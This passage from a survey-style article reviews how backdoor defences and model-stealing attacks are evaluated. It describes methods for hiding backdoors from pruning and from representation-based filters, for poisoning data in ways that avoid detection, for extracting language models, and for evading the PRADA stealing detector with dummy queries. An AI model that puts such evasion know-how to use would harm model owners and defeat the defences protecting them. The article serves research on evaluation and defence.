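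Pruning was harder to evade. The attacker needed 1,000 passes through the training data instead of 30. Pruning eventually removed the hidden backdoor from the VGG network on CIFAR-10, but only after accuracy had fallen to 20%. Tan and Shokri left out two of the four settings because pruning had already failed there against the ordinary backdoor.

They also designed an attack for pruning alone. Suppose a unit that carries the backdoor averages 0.2 on clean inputs and 4.2 on triggered ones, while an ordinary unit's averages differ by 0.5. Pruning removes the unit with the larger difference first, which is the backdoor unit at 4.0. If the attacker scales the backdoor unit's activity down to a tenth, its difference falls to 0.4 and the ordinary unit is removed first. The next layer can make up for the weaker signal with larger weights. With this attack on the DenseNet traffic-sign model, accuracy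 collapsed under pruning while the attack success rate went up.

### Whose network does the defender inspect?

The problem with the results for the two filters is that the representations came from the attacker's network, which had learned to disguise them. Spectral signatures is supposed to begin with the defender training a network on the suspect data. A defender with the data could do this and use the new network's representations. Because the data contain only an ordinary white square, the results should match those for the ordinary backdoor, where the attack success rate never exceeded 1.9%.

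The attack works against someone who takes both the data and the model from the attacker and trusts the model enough to check the data with it. That's possible, but the filter was designed for a different situation.

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) make a similar objection in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*. Tan and Shokri's attacker controls the whole training process, so the attack lies outside the usual threat model for poisoning, in which the victim trains the network. Qi and colleagues argue that nobody had yet shown that an attacker who could only poison data could hide a backdoor from these filters.

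Their own attack stays within that limit:

1. Add a weakened trigger to some training pictures, using different fragments of it in different pictures.
2. Give most or some of these pictures the attacker's label, and leave the rest correctly labelled.
3. When the victim's model is in use, send inputs with the full-strength trigger.

If half of 100 triggered pictures keep their correct labels, the network can't just learn that the trigger means "cat", because that rule would be wrong 50 times. It must also use the rest of the picture, so its representations of triggered and clean pictures become more alike. This also weakens the backdoor, which is why the attacker uses the full trigger only after training. Using different fragments of the trigger in the training pictures keeps the poisoned ones from forming a distinct cluster.

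Qi and colleagues report that their attack evaded filters that rely on poisoned and clean samples having separate representations, with a high attack success rate and little loss of clean accuracy. This is better evidence than Tan and Shokri's result that a data-poisoning attacker can evade these filters. Tan and Shokri's result remains relevant to anyone who downloads a finished model.

### Three pitfalls

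Veldanda and Garg (2020), in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, looked at how researchers were testing defences. (Siddharth Garg also co-wrote the paper on road signs.) Their attacker trains a model and uploads it, and the victim downloads it and has only a small set of clean examples to check it with. They identify three common pitfalls:

- Researchers test a defence on backdoors trained with one group of settings. Fine-pruning, which removes units that clean inputs don't use, had worked on a face-recognition backdoor triggered by sunglasses. It failed when Veldanda and Garg trained the same backdoor with different settings, because clean inputs now used those units too.
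- They make narrow assumptions about the trigger or its effect, for example that it's a small patch, or that every triggered input gets the same label.
- They don't try an adaptive attack, even when the defence rests on an assumption that an attacker could deliberately violate. One defence, ABS, assumes that a single internal unit can set off the backdoor. A backdoor that needs two shapes in the picture at once got past it.

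They built nine kinds of backdoored model and tried five defences, though ABS ran on only one of the nine because its published program was so restricted. These are some of the results:

| Trigger | Attack success rate after fine-pruning | Attack success rate after Neural Cleanse | Triggered inputs that STRIP missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-it note on a traffic sign | 99.69% | 12.39% | 100% |
| Sunglasses | 95.97% | 38.09%* | 10.34% |
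| Yellow triangle and red square together | 99.62% | 99.82%* | 22.22% |
| Fixed noise, with correct training labels | 14.68% | 4.77%* | 43.45% |
| Pattern that turns each digit into the next | 57.35% | failed to run properly | 99.22% |

\* Veldanda and Garg told the defence which label the attacker had chosen.

Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger and then trains it out of the model. It worked well against the Post-it note, a small patch with one target label, which is the kind of trigger it was designed for. STRIP blends each input with several clean pictures and flags the input if the predicted label stays the same, assuming that a trigger overrides everything else in the picture. With a threshold that rejected 3% of clean inputs, it missed nearly all the triggered digits in the last row, because the wrong label in that attack depends on which digit is in the picture.

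Veldanda and Garg recommend that researchers try a wide range of training settings for the attack and tune the attack and defence against each other, address a well-defined but broad range of threats, and make a reasonable attempt at an adaptive attack. Their advice is sensible but much less detailed than the 2019 checklist for evasion, which helps researchers notice when an attack isn't working properly.

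The demand that a defence be broad is also debatable. A defence that stops only small patches may be useful if the paper states that limit, and its failure against a sunglasses trigger doesn't refute the narrower claim. A defence that fails within its stated limits is a more serious case.

### Failures without an adaptive attack

Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, looked for such failures in three well-known defences. Neural Cleanse provides the clearest example. For each class, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign other inputs to that class. If the size t for one class is unusually small, this suggests a planted trigger. The defence measures this with an anomaly index and raises the alarm if the index is above 2:

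index = |min t − median t| / (1.4826 · median |t − median t|)

Suppose the sizes for five classes are 20, 90, 100, 110 and 120. The median is 100. The distances from it are 80, 10, 0, 10 and 20, and their median is 10. The index for the first class is 80/(1.4826 × 10), or about 5.4, so the defence flags a backdoor.

Suppose there are only two classes, with trigger sizes of 20 and 120. The median is 70 and both sizes are 50 away from it, so the index is 50/(1.4826 · 50), or about 0.67. Any two different sizes give the same result, because the median is always halfway between them. Neural Cleanse can therefore never detect a backdoor in a model with two classes, however obvious the trigger is.

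Neural Cleanse also performed poorly on larger networks. Qiu and colleagues trained a clean and a backdoored version of four network designs on each of two datasets, using a trigger that covered 3.5% of the image. Neural Cleanse told the two versions apart in only one of the eight cases, flagging both in two cases and clearing both in the other five. Qiu and colleagues still consider it the most robust of the three defences they examined.

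None of this required an attacker who knew about the defence. An adaptive attack targets a defence's weakest point, but researchers usually run it on only a few datasets and networks, and they could miss this failure if they never try a two-class model. Backdoor defences need to be tested on a variety of datasets and networks as well as against an adaptive attacker.

### What 183 papers tested

A shared benchmark can provide some of that variety. BackdoorBench, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2022, compares defences under standard conditions. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a unified framework that covers only 12 defences and a limited range of threat models.

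A backdoor benchmark also has to plant the backdoor before the defence runs, so a standard collection of poisoned data or models can't include backdoors designed against a later defence. Someone has to design a new backdoor to test that defence. RobustBench largely avoids this difficulty because it attacks finished models.

Abad and colleagues surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading conferences on security or machine learning. They recorded how each paper had tested its defence:

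- About 58% considered an adaptive attacker. The share was roughly 67% at the security conferences and 55% at the machine-learning ones.
- Over 73% used MNIST or CIFAR-10, and about 20% used ImageNet.
- Fewer than half reported clean accuracy, while most reported the attack success rate.
- About 5% reported how long the defence took to run.
- All five of the most popular attacks dated from 2021 or earlier.

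The introduction also claims that researchers "almost never" test defences against attackers who know about them, which conflicts with the 58% figure. The count is more reliable, though a paper can consider an adaptive attacker without testing the defence against a strong one.

They then ran 16 defences themselves (some passages in the paper give 15). They used five attacks, four network designs and three datasets, with poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20% and a test with no poison. This came to more than 3,000 experiments and over 170 days of computing. These are average results on CIFAR-100 at a poisoning rate of 0.5%:

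| Defence | When it acts | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIBD | After training | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Metasift | Before training | 8.3% | 12.6% |
| NAD | After training | 32.0% | 65.1% |
| PDB | During training | 34.3% | 64.6% |
| Spectral signatures | During training | 41.4% | 53.6% |
| BadExpert | After training | 66.8% | 81.0% |

AIBD would look perfect in a paper that reported only the attack success rate. The ranking of defences also depends on the dataset. On ImageNet, only Metasift worked, keeping the attack success rate to at most about 1% with clean accuracy of roughly 66–80%. The other defences failed to stop the backdoor, left the model unusable or did not finish running.

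Spectral signatures did far worse here than in Tan and Shokri's tests. At a poisoning rate of 5%, attacks still succeeded 79.6% of the time on average, compared with at most 1.5% for the ordinary backdoors in the earlier paper. The tests differ in many ways, including the dataset and most of the attacks. Tan and Shokri also set the filter using the expected amount of poison, while Abad and colleagues used every defence's default settings, which they admit probably made several defences look worse than they are.

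Their experiments can't replace adaptive tests, because they ran the same five attacks against every defence. One result suggests that these attacks didn't make full use of the threat model. Against a defence called Trap and Replace, the average attack success rate on CIFAR-100 fell from 26.7% to 18.1% when the poisoning rate doubled from 0.5% to 1%. An attacker who may poison 1% of the data can choose to poison only 0.5%, so a well-adapted attack should never do worse with the larger allowance. The drop could be partly chance, since the attack success rate varied a lot between repeated runs for more than half of the defences they checked.

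An appendix sets out guidelines for future work:

1. Use different kinds of network, dataset and attack, instead of many similar ones.
2. Give every defence in a comparison the same amount of tuning.
3. Report running time, and what the defence does to a model with no backdoor.
4. Repeat the experiments and report how much the results vary.
5. Always test an adaptive attacker.
6. Maintain a public list of baseline results that every paper reports.

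### Have guidelines for backdoors "been established"?

Oliynyk and colleagues write that guidelines for testing backdoor defences "have been established", but the paper they cite, by Tan and Shokri, doesn't contain any. Tan and Shokri criticise earlier defences for ignoring adaptive attackers and call for defences that take them into account, but most of their paper describes an attack and its results. The results show that static tests of backdoor defences can be badly misleading. The 2017 study of ten detectors showed roughly the same for evasion, on a larger scale, and the checklist for evasion followed two years later.

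The claim is still partly true, because better sources support it. Veldanda and Garg's 2020 recommendations, which they called guidelines, included adaptive attacks. Abad and colleagues offer a longer list and note that their advice on adaptive attackers agrees with earlier studies. A researcher could have found instructions for testing a backdoor defence with an adaptive attack well before 2025.

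About 42% of the papers in the survey do not consider an adaptive attacker at all. This is evidence against calling the guidelines "established", which suggests that the field has agreed on them and generally follows them. The figure covers eight years, so recent practice may be better. Abad and colleagues nevertheless complain of a "lack of clear evaluation guidelines" and want the community to agree on a standard protocol. Cinà and colleagues, whose survey Oliynyk and colleagues also cite, discuss unresolved problems with evaluating defences too, and Kathrin Grosse co-wrote both papers.

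The guidelines recommend testing against an adaptive attacker, but they offer little help with the hardest part, which is judging whether the attack was any good. Evasion researchers can check that an attack's success rate reaches 100% when the size of the perturbation is unlimited, or plant an adversarial example and see whether the attack finds it. Neither list of guidelines for backdoors includes a comparable check. Backdoor research has well-described threat models and some published advice on adaptive testing, but that advice is less detailed than the advice for evasion, and many papers don't follow it.

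## The missing threat model for model stealing

Research on model stealing had a threat model as early as 2016, when Tramèr and colleagues described attackers who want a close copy of the target model using as few queries as possible, and who know no more about its training data than the service reveals. Some of these attackers can send the model any list of feature values, while others can send only raw material, such as an email, which the service converts into features by a method they may not know. The paper also gives three motives: avoiding query fees, learning about private training data, and preparing to evade the model.

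Their attacks exploited the structure of particular kinds of model. They attacked logistic regression models by solving equations. That doesn't work for a decision tree, which sorts inputs through a series of tests. But BigML, an online prediction service, returned precise confidence values that differed from one path through the tree to another. The attackers used these values to identify each input's path, and copied one tree with 1,150 queries and another with 4,013.

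Most later attacks don't need such insight into the target. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) reviewed more than 100 papers on model stealing and found that the great majority of attacks train a substitute model on the target's answers.

### Training a substitute

A typical attack goes like this:

1. Collect or generate some inputs, such as photographs from the internet.
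2. Send them to the target model and record its answers.
3. Train a substitute on these inputs, using the target's answers as labels.
4. Use the substitute to choose or create more inputs.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the query budget runs out.

The simplest attacks stop after step 3. None of the steps requires the attacker to know what kind of model the target is.

Suppose the target model has one feature, x, between 0 and 1, and outputs "dog" if x is above 0.7 and "cat" otherwise. The attacker queries 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and receives "cat" for the first three and "dog" for the last two. A simple substitute model puts the boundary halfway between 0.5 and 0.75, at 0.625. Its output differs from the target's between 0.625 and 0.7, so its fidelity is 92.5% on inputs spread evenly over the range.

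The attacker then queries 0.625, where the substitute is least certain. The answer "cat" moves the substitute's boundary to 0.6875 and raises fidelity to 98.75%. The attacker would probably have learned nothing from a random sixth query, because three quarters of the range lies outside the gap between 0.5 and 0.75.

Choosing queries in this way is called active learning. A related method, adversarial augmentation, makes adversarial examples for the substitute and queries the target for their labels. These examples lie close to the substitute's boundary, so the labels show where the boundary is wrong.

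Step 4 can use up a query budget quickly. *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (2026) describes attacks that create one new input from every existing one, which doubles the number of queries each round. An attacker who starts with 150 pictures has used 4,800 queries after five rounds, and a sixth round would exceed a budget of 5,000.

### What counts as a copy

Matthew Jagielski and colleagues distinguished three goals for these attacks in 2020. In the following definitions, f is the target, f̂ is the substitute and y is the correct label:

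- Functional equivalence: f̂(x) = f(x) for every possible input x.
- Fidelity: f̂(x) = f(x) for as many inputs as possible from a particular source, usually the kind of input that the target was built for.
- Task accuracy: f̂(x) = y for as many of those inputs as possible.

Functional equivalence is the strictest goal, and no test on a sample of inputs can establish it. An attacker who recovers every parameter of a logistic regression model has achieved it. Tramèr and colleagues had already measured agreement in two ways, on ordinary test data and on random points from the whole input space. The first estimates fidelity. The second estimates how far the copy is from functional equivalence, but it is a poor guide to fidelity for image classifiers because a random point in their input space looks like television static.

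Papers also use different names for fidelity. The 2023 survey lists "agreement", "similarity" and "extraction accuracy" among them. "Extraction accuracy" is easy to mistake for task accuracy, and substitutes can rank differently on task accuracy than on fidelity.

Suppose a target gets 90 of 100 test inputs right. Substitute A gets 85 right and agrees with the target on 80, while substitute B gets 82 right and agrees with it on 90. This is one way the answers could break down:

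| Target's answer | Substitute's answer | Substitute A | Substitute B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 80 | 82 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 8 |
| Wrong | Right | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | 0 | 8 |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | 5 | 2 |

A has the higher task accuracy and corrects five of the target's ten errors, so someone who wants to sell a rival service should prefer it. B has the higher fidelity and reproduces eight of those errors, which makes it the better choice for finding inputs that the target gets wrong.

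A reader can't work out one measure from the other. If a paper reports only that the target gets 90% right and the substitute 85%, fidelity could be anywhere from 75% to 95%. Yet papers often omit fidelity. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) tabulates 44 papers on stealing image classifiers. In that table, 38 papers reported accuracy and 18 reported fidelity, but only 12 reported both.

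Fidelity also depends on the target's accuracy. *Attackers Can Do Better* trained 180 substitutes against each of three CIFAR-10 classifiers, whose accuracy ranged from 91.76% to 97.14%. The substitutes copied the target's correct answers much more reliably than its errors. Suppose a substitute matches 95% of the target's correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Its fidelity is 89.5% if the target is right 90% of the time, and 93.4% if the target is right 97% of the time. A paper that attacks a more accurate target may therefore report a higher fidelity without having a better attack.

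Two substitutes with the same fidelity can behave differently. If each disagrees with the target on a different 10 of 100 inputs, the substitutes may disagree with each other on 20. One of them might make all its mistakes on a single group of people. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) therefore compares stolen models on fairness as well as fidelity.

### Transferability and its missing standard

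Some papers report a third measure, transferability, which is the share of adversarial examples made for the substitute that also fool the target. It is meant to show how well the two models agree near their decision boundaries, and it matters most to a thief planning an evasion attack.

The result depends heavily on the perturbation budget ε. In the one-feature example, the substitute's boundary is at 0.6875 and the target's is at 0.7. An attack starts from a cat input at 0.6 and raises x by the whole budget. With ε = 0.09, the input moves to 0.69, which fools the substitute but not the target, so the substitute scores 0% on this input. With ε = 0.2, the input moves to 0.8 and fools both, so the same substitute scores 100%.

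Oliynyk and colleagues, whose 2025 claim about model stealing is examined here, collected the settings of 12 papers that reported transferability. One paper allowed pixel values to change by up to 0.01, another allowed up to 0.5, and a third tried eight limits between 0.05 and 0.9. A change of 0.5 is enough to turn any picture plain grey, so a high score at that limit is weak evidence that the substitute resembles the target. Most of the 12 used the fast gradient sign method or projected gradient descent, which also differ in strength.

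Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot compare attacks using the published transferability scores. They recommend borrowing better methods from evasion research, which already has stronger attacks and shared benchmarks.

### Forty-seven papers and 24 kinds of attacker

Oliynyk and colleagues found 97 papers on stealing a model's behaviour and analysed the largest group, the 47 that train substitutes for image classifiers. Most of these papers did not set out a full threat model, so Oliynyk and colleagues had to infer it from the experiments.

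They describe the attacker's goal by the measures that a paper reports and the attacker's capability by the query budget. They sort the attacker's knowledge like this:

| What the attacker knows about | Categories |
|---|---|
| Data | The target's original data; other data from the same problem domain; data from another domain; no real data |
| The target's answers | Classes only; confidence values; explanations or gradients |
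| The target's architecture | Known and used for the substitute; unknown, so the substitute has a different one |

Here, an explanation is extra information about why the model gave its answer, such as which pixels mattered most. Four kinds of data, three kinds of answer and two cases for architecture make 24 combinations.

The 47 papers are spread thinly over these combinations. The most popular combination is an attacker who has data from another domain, sees only the predicted classes and uses a different architecture from the target model. It contains at most 11 papers, two of which may not belong because they don't make clear what the attacker knows about the architecture. A quarter of the combinations contain no papers, and more than half contain three or fewer. Nobody had studied an attacker who receives explanations or gradients and has real pictures other than the original data.

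Attackers who have data from the same domain have also received little attention, although they may be the most realistic case. Someone who wants to copy a classifier of dogs and cats can easily find pictures of dogs and cats.

Oliynyk and colleagues argue that a fair comparison is possible only between attacks with the same combination. That is stricter than necessary. An attacker who receives confidence values can also use any attack that needs only classes, by the same logic as Fenaux and Kerschbaum's ranking of the evasion attacker's knowledge. If a class-only attack achieves 90% fidelity and an attack that uses confidence values achieves 85% on the same target with the same number of queries, the class-only attack is clearly better. The comparison is inconclusive only if the attack that uses confidence values does better. Oliynyk and colleagues make such a comparison themselves in *Attackers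 Can Do Better*, reporting that their results often match those of attacks that assume a stronger attacker.

In another respect, the rule isn't strict enough, because two papers can share a combination and still attack different targets on different datasets. CIFAR-10 appears in 38 of the 47 papers, but CIFAR-100 in only eight, and 13 papers used target networks of their own design. Even the 11 papers in the largest group may therefore have few directly comparable results.

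### When is an attack data-free?

Sorting the papers also required decisions about what the categories mean. Three cases caused particular difficulty:

| What the attacker does | Possible categories | Oliynyk and colleagues' choice |
|---|---|---|
| Trains the substitute on half of a dataset after the owner trained the target on the other half | Original data, or the same domain | Original data |
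| Uses general photographs that happen to include some of the target's classes | The same domain, or another domain | Another domain, because most of the pictures are unrelated |
| Trains an image generator on real photographs, then trains the substitute only on generated pictures | Another domain, or data-free | Data-free |

Some researchers use "original data" to mean only the exact pictures the target model was trained on, while others include any picture from the same source. Neither definition is ideal, because each groups together attackers who probably differ in strength. The broad definition puts an attacker who has stolen the owner's training files in the same category as one who only has other pictures from the same source, while the narrow definition groups this second attacker with someone who collected pictures of cats and dogs from the internet.

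The dispute over what "data-free" means is more serious. In the stricter sense, the attacker uses no real data at any stage. Oliynyk and colleagues use a looser sense, in which the attacker may use real data to build a generator but not to train the substitute. Wang and Luan instead consider whether the attacker has prior knowledge of the target's training data.

In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues call one attack data-free, although its pictures come from Stable Diffusion, a public image generator trained on an enormous number of real photographs. The attacker never handles a real picture, but the generated ones are meant to resemble the target's data. The attacker therefore seems closer to having data from the same domain than to having none. Oliynyk and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who download a generator are using real data implicitly.

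The substitute may contain similar hidden help. For example, the attacker in *Knockoff Nets*, a well-known 2018 paper, knows nothing about the target's training data or internals, or even what its outputs mean. But Aalto University (2019) lists access to a large pre-trained model among that attacker's capabilities. A network trained on ImageNet can recognise fur, wheels and faces before the attacker sends any queries, so the substitute's final accuracy doesn't show how much it learned from the target.

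Only 18 of the 47 papers state whether the substitute was pre-trained, and only seven state whether the target was. Oliynyk and colleagues therefore left pre-training out of their 24 combinations, although they think it should be included. Pre-training can matter for both the substitute and the target. *Attackers Can Do Better* found that substitutes trained from scratch copied targets trained from scratch better than they copied pre-trained targets.

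### Queries allowed and queries needed

Papers often use "query budget" and "number of queries" interchangeably. Oliynyk and colleagues use "query budget" only for an outside limit, such as the service's rules, the attacker's money or the risk of detection. The number of queries is how many the attack needs to work. An attack is feasible if this number is within the query budget.

Suppose a paper gives its attacker 50,000 queries, but the substitute model stops improving after 20,000. In a table that records the maximum, this attack appears to need all 50,000. Oliynyk and colleagues had to record the maximum because they found it hard to work out from the papers how many queries the attacks had needed.

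Most experiments used fewer than 50,000 queries. Attacks with real pictures usually send no more queries than there are pictures in the target's training set. Attacks with artificial data often send more than a million queries, and at least 100 for every training picture, which comes to at least five million for the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10.

These attacks need so many queries partly because the generator has to be trained to produce useful pictures. *FlowGuard* (2026) describes one such attack, MAZE, which trains a generator and a substitute together. The generator turns random noise into pictures, which at first are hardly more meaningful than the noise. It improves by finding pictures that the substitute gets wrong, and the attacker has to query the target on every picture to identify these mistakes. An attacker with real photographs can skip this stage, because the photographs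 already contain the shapes and textures that the target has learned to recognise.

Five million queries are not necessarily expensive. In 2016, according to Tramèr and colleagues, Google set a minimum price of $0.50 per 1,000 queries for models on its service. At that price, five million queries would have cost $2,500, and the 50,000 queries of a more typical attack $25. Detection and rate limits may be the bigger obstacle. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, many practitioners allowed outsiders few queries or none.

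*Attackers Can Do Better* suggests that attackers don't need millions of queries. It reports that an attack using Stable Diffusion images and at most 45,000 queries achieved fidelity and accuracy comparable to those of earlier data-free attacks that used about 100 times as many. It also notes that none of the earlier papers with artificial data had tried to choose their queries efficiently. However, much of the learning had already happened when Stable Diffusion was trained, so the result doesn't mean that an attacker who starts with nothing can manage with 45,000 queries.

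The raw count also doesn't account for some models being harder to copy than others. The 2023 survey proposed dividing queries by the number of parameters in the target, while the preferred divisor in the 2025 papers is the size of the target's training set. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, one target network has about 5 million parameters and another has about 21 million. If each receives 45,000 queries, that is 0.009 and 0.002 queries per parameter, so the attack on the larger network looks four times as efficient. Per training picture, the figure is about 0.9 for both. Dividing by training set size seems fairer here because the task is the same, but it treats a small greyscale digit and a detailed photograph as equally hard to learn from.

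### Copying the style of a language model

All 47 papers attack image classifiers, and Oliynyk and colleagues doubt that the results carry over to more complex models. Their main evidence comes from Gudibande and colleagues, who tried in 2023 to imitate ChatGPT by training open language models on its answers. The imitations learned to write like ChatGPT but remained much less factually accurate.

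This resembles the difference between substitutes A and B. The imitation would count as a success if we measured how similar the answers look, but not if we measured how often they are correct. A fluent answer in the right format can also mislead human judges who don't check the facts.

Later papers disagree about how general the finding is. *From Models to Services* (2026) still cites it as a reason to think imitation is a limited threat to the most advanced models. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites other work as showing that attackers with few resources can achieve performance similar to that of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Both could be true, since an imitation may do well on one narrow task and badly on questions that need broad knowledge.

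Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, tested six attacks under the same conditions. They cite both 2025 papers by Oliynyk's group when they complain that earlier results are hard to compare. Their attacker sees only text, has 1,000 queries, and trains a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to imitate one with 70 billion. They measured accuracy on six sets of questions, and used BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are in meaning, to compare the substitute's answers with the target's:

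| Attack | Average accuracy | Similarity to the target's answers |
|---|---|---|
| SODA | 61.12% | 0.338 |
| SeqKD | 61.10% | 0.337 |
| Model Leeching | 61.05% | 0.073 |
| QEDKS | 59.10% | 0.349 |
| LoRD | 57.41% | 0.289 |
| GAD | 55.80% | 0.148 |

Model Leeching trains the substitute only on the final answers it extracts from the target's text, so the substitute was as accurate as the best of the others but wrote very differently from the target. This is almost the opposite of what Gudibande and colleagues had observed. QEDKS, which trains on complete answers, produced the substitute whose wording was closest to the target's.

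The 8-billion-parameter model could already answer questions before the attack, but the comparison doesn't include its accuracy at that point, so we can't tell how much of the 61% Model Leeching stole. SeqKD, which simply trains on the target's answers, had about the same accuracy with 100 queries as with 10,000. This suggests that the substitute had most of that accuracy from the start, which is another example of the problem with pre-trained substitutes.

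More queries sometimes made the copy worse. Model Leeching and QEDKS lost accuracy as the query budget rose from 100 to 10,000, and SeqKD and SODA became much less similar to the target at 10,000. An attacker with 10,000 queries can use only 100 of them, so these results show a fault in how the attacks train on more data, not a limit on what an attacker could steal. Evasion researchers likewise treat a success rate that falls as ε rises as a sign of a broken attack.

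### Before, during and beyond the experiments

Oliynyk and colleagues' recommendations follow from the gaps they found. Before experimenting, researchers should specify the attacker's data, the kind of answers the target returns, what the attacker knows about its architecture, any pre-trained models and the query budget. If the attacker needs the target to label a validation set, those queries should count too. One of the attackers in *Attackers Can Do Better* could be described like this:

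- Goal: copy the behaviour of a CIFAR-10 classifier, measured by accuracy and fidelity.
- Data: artificial pictures from a public image generator.
- Answers: the predicted class only.
- Architecture: unknown, so the attacker uses ResNet-18 against a ResNet-34 target.
- Pre-training: the substitute starts from a network trained on ImageNet.
- Query budget: 45,000.

The experiment then has to match the description. Researchers should check whether the attacker's pictures overlap with the target's training or test data. To compare their attack with an older one, they should use the same target or train a new target to about the same accuracy.

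During the experiments, researchers should compare the attack with others that make the same assumptions, and report accuracy, fidelity and the target's accuracy on an unaltered test set. They should relate the number of queries to the difficulty of the task, and remove parts of the attack one at a time to see which ones help. For example, running the attack with random queries would show whether its method of choosing queries improves the results enough to justify the effort.

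The advice beyond the usual experiments is to try the attack on a real service and against existing defences, publish negative results, release the code and report serious weaknesses responsibly. Some of these aims conflict, since copying a company's model may harm its owner. Researchers also usually can't inspect that model or prevent it from changing during the experiment. Oliynyk and colleagues still recommend testing real services, because the owners learn little from an attack that works only in a laboratory.

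This is useful advice on reporting, but it doesn't help researchers tell whether an attack is as strong as it could be. The 2019 checklist for evasion has tests for that, such as the one with no limit on ε. A similar test for stealing might give the attacker a very large budget and the target's exact training data, architecture and confidence values. If fidelity stayed low, the training procedure would probably be at fault. Oliynyk and colleagues say tools for finding such faults would be highly useful, but leave them to future work.

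### Was the threat model new?

The 2025 paper claims to offer the first comprehensive threat model for model stealing and the first recommendations for designing and evaluating attacks. The claim about recommendations is wrong, because the 2023 survey, by three of the same four people, already lists "recommendations for how to design and evaluate model stealing attacks" among its contributions. The newer recommendations may well be better.

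The claim about the threat model holds up better, though it depends on what "comprehensive" means. Tramèr and colleagues described their own attackers carefully but did not classify anyone else's. Jagielski and colleagues classified attackers' goals into three types, which the 2025 paper adopts. According to the 2023 survey, they covered only nine attacks, all on neural networks, and the three goals leave out what the attacker knows and how many queries the attacker may send.

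Nearer competitors exist. Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*, sort attacks on models in phones and other devices into four kinds of threat model:

- In an app-based attack, the thief unpacks an app and takes the model file.
- In a device-based attack, the thief reads the model from memory while the app is running.
- In a communication-based attack, the thief infers the model from traces such as timing, power use or traffic between parts of the device.
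- In a model-based attack, the thief sends queries and trains a substitute.

This scheme covers more kinds of attack than the 2025 paper. It also shows that the query budget isn't always relevant, because someone who copies a file needs no queries and gets a perfect copy. Nayan and colleagues cite a 2019 study that extracted 211 models from 16,500 Android apps, of which only 39.2% were obfuscated and 19.2% encrypted. But the scheme would put all 47 papers on image classifiers in the model-based category. It can't distinguish an attacker with the target's own training data from one with random noise, so it doesn't solve the problem of comparing them.

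The closest forerunner is *Attackers Can Do Better*, by the three people who wrote the 2023 survey. Its table of 44 papers already records the attacker's data, the target's answers, whether the architectures match and which measures each paper reports. The later paper adds query budgets, the 24 combinations and a longer discussion of ambiguous cases. Zhao and colleagues published a survey in the same month as the later paper, with its own threat model and a section on evaluation. They too claim to present the first unified and comprehensive framework. However, their glossary defines fidelity only as how closely the substitute matches the target, which would fit almost any of the measures above.

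The 2025 paper therefore arguably has the most detailed threat model for one kind of attack, training substitutes for image classifiers. Oliynyk and colleagues say that the threat model transfers to other fields with changes to its categories and measures, but they haven't tested this on a comparable set of papers.

Some papers from 2026 specify their attackers fully. *Dagger* (2026), an attack on networks that analyse graphs, separates attackers who want task accuracy from those who want fidelity, lets both see only predicted classes, and limits their queries to 5% of the target's training graph. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) allows 500 queries and measures fidelity by R², which compares numerical outputs instead of classes. A substitute that returns 0.6 for "cat" whenever the target returns 0.9 predicts the same class, but could have a poor R². Readers therefore can't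 compare the two papers' results, even though both papers state what they measured.

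## Testing defences against model stealing

A defence against model stealing has to keep answering honest customers while making the model harder to copy. In their 2023 survey, Oliynyk and colleagues write that attackers can fool many of these defences, that others work only under specific conditions, and that nobody had compared them comprehensively. In 2025, Oliynyk and colleagues added that work on defences is slower because researchers cannot evaluate attacks objectively.

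Three well-known defences against model stealing, which work in quite different ways, all came with some kind of adaptive test, meaning a test against an attacker who knows about the defence. The tests varied in quality, and their omissions matter more than the fact that they were run.

### Watching the queries

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, try to recognise a thief by how the thief's queries relate to one another. Simplified slightly, their detector works like this:

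1. For each new query, find the most similar earlier query from the same customer that the target model put in the same class, and record the distance between them.
2. Once there are more than 100 distances, discard the extreme ones.
3. Calculate W, a statistic between 0 and 1 that is low when the distances don't follow a bell curve.
4. Raise the alarm if W is below a threshold δ.

The distances between an honest customer's queries should roughly follow a bell curve, but many thieves make new queries by altering old ones in fixed steps. One attack that Juuti and colleagues tested shifts every pixel by 0.1. This puts each new digit at an ℓ2 distance of about 2.8 from the one it came from, so the distances cluster around that value.

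They tested four attacks, two of them their own (T-RND and COLOR), on a digit classifier and a classifier of German traffic signs. Their attackers have only a few real pictures and must create the rest. These are the numbers of queries each attack made before the alarm:

| Target and threshold | Line search | Adversarial augmentation | T-RND | COLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, δ = 0.96 | 5,560 | 120 | 130 | not tested |
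| Traffic signs, δ = 0.87 | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 550 |
| Traffic signs, δ = 0.94 | 5,020 | 430 | 440 | 440 |

The first two settings raised no false alarms for simulated honest customers, most of whom sent randomly chosen pictures. The third detected every attack, but it raised many false alarms when a customer sent photographs of the same sign while approaching it, as a self-driving car would. T-RND went undetected at the lower threshold because its large steps happened to produce distances like those of honest customers.

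Citing Kerckhoffs' principle, Juuti and colleagues then considered an attacker who knows the whole algorithm, including δ. This attacker adds dummy queries, useless for training the substitute, to make the distances look normal. An attack of 1,600 queries on the digit classifier needed 14,274 dummy queries. Across all the attacks and both targets, the attacker had to add three to ten times as many dummy queries as the original attack used.

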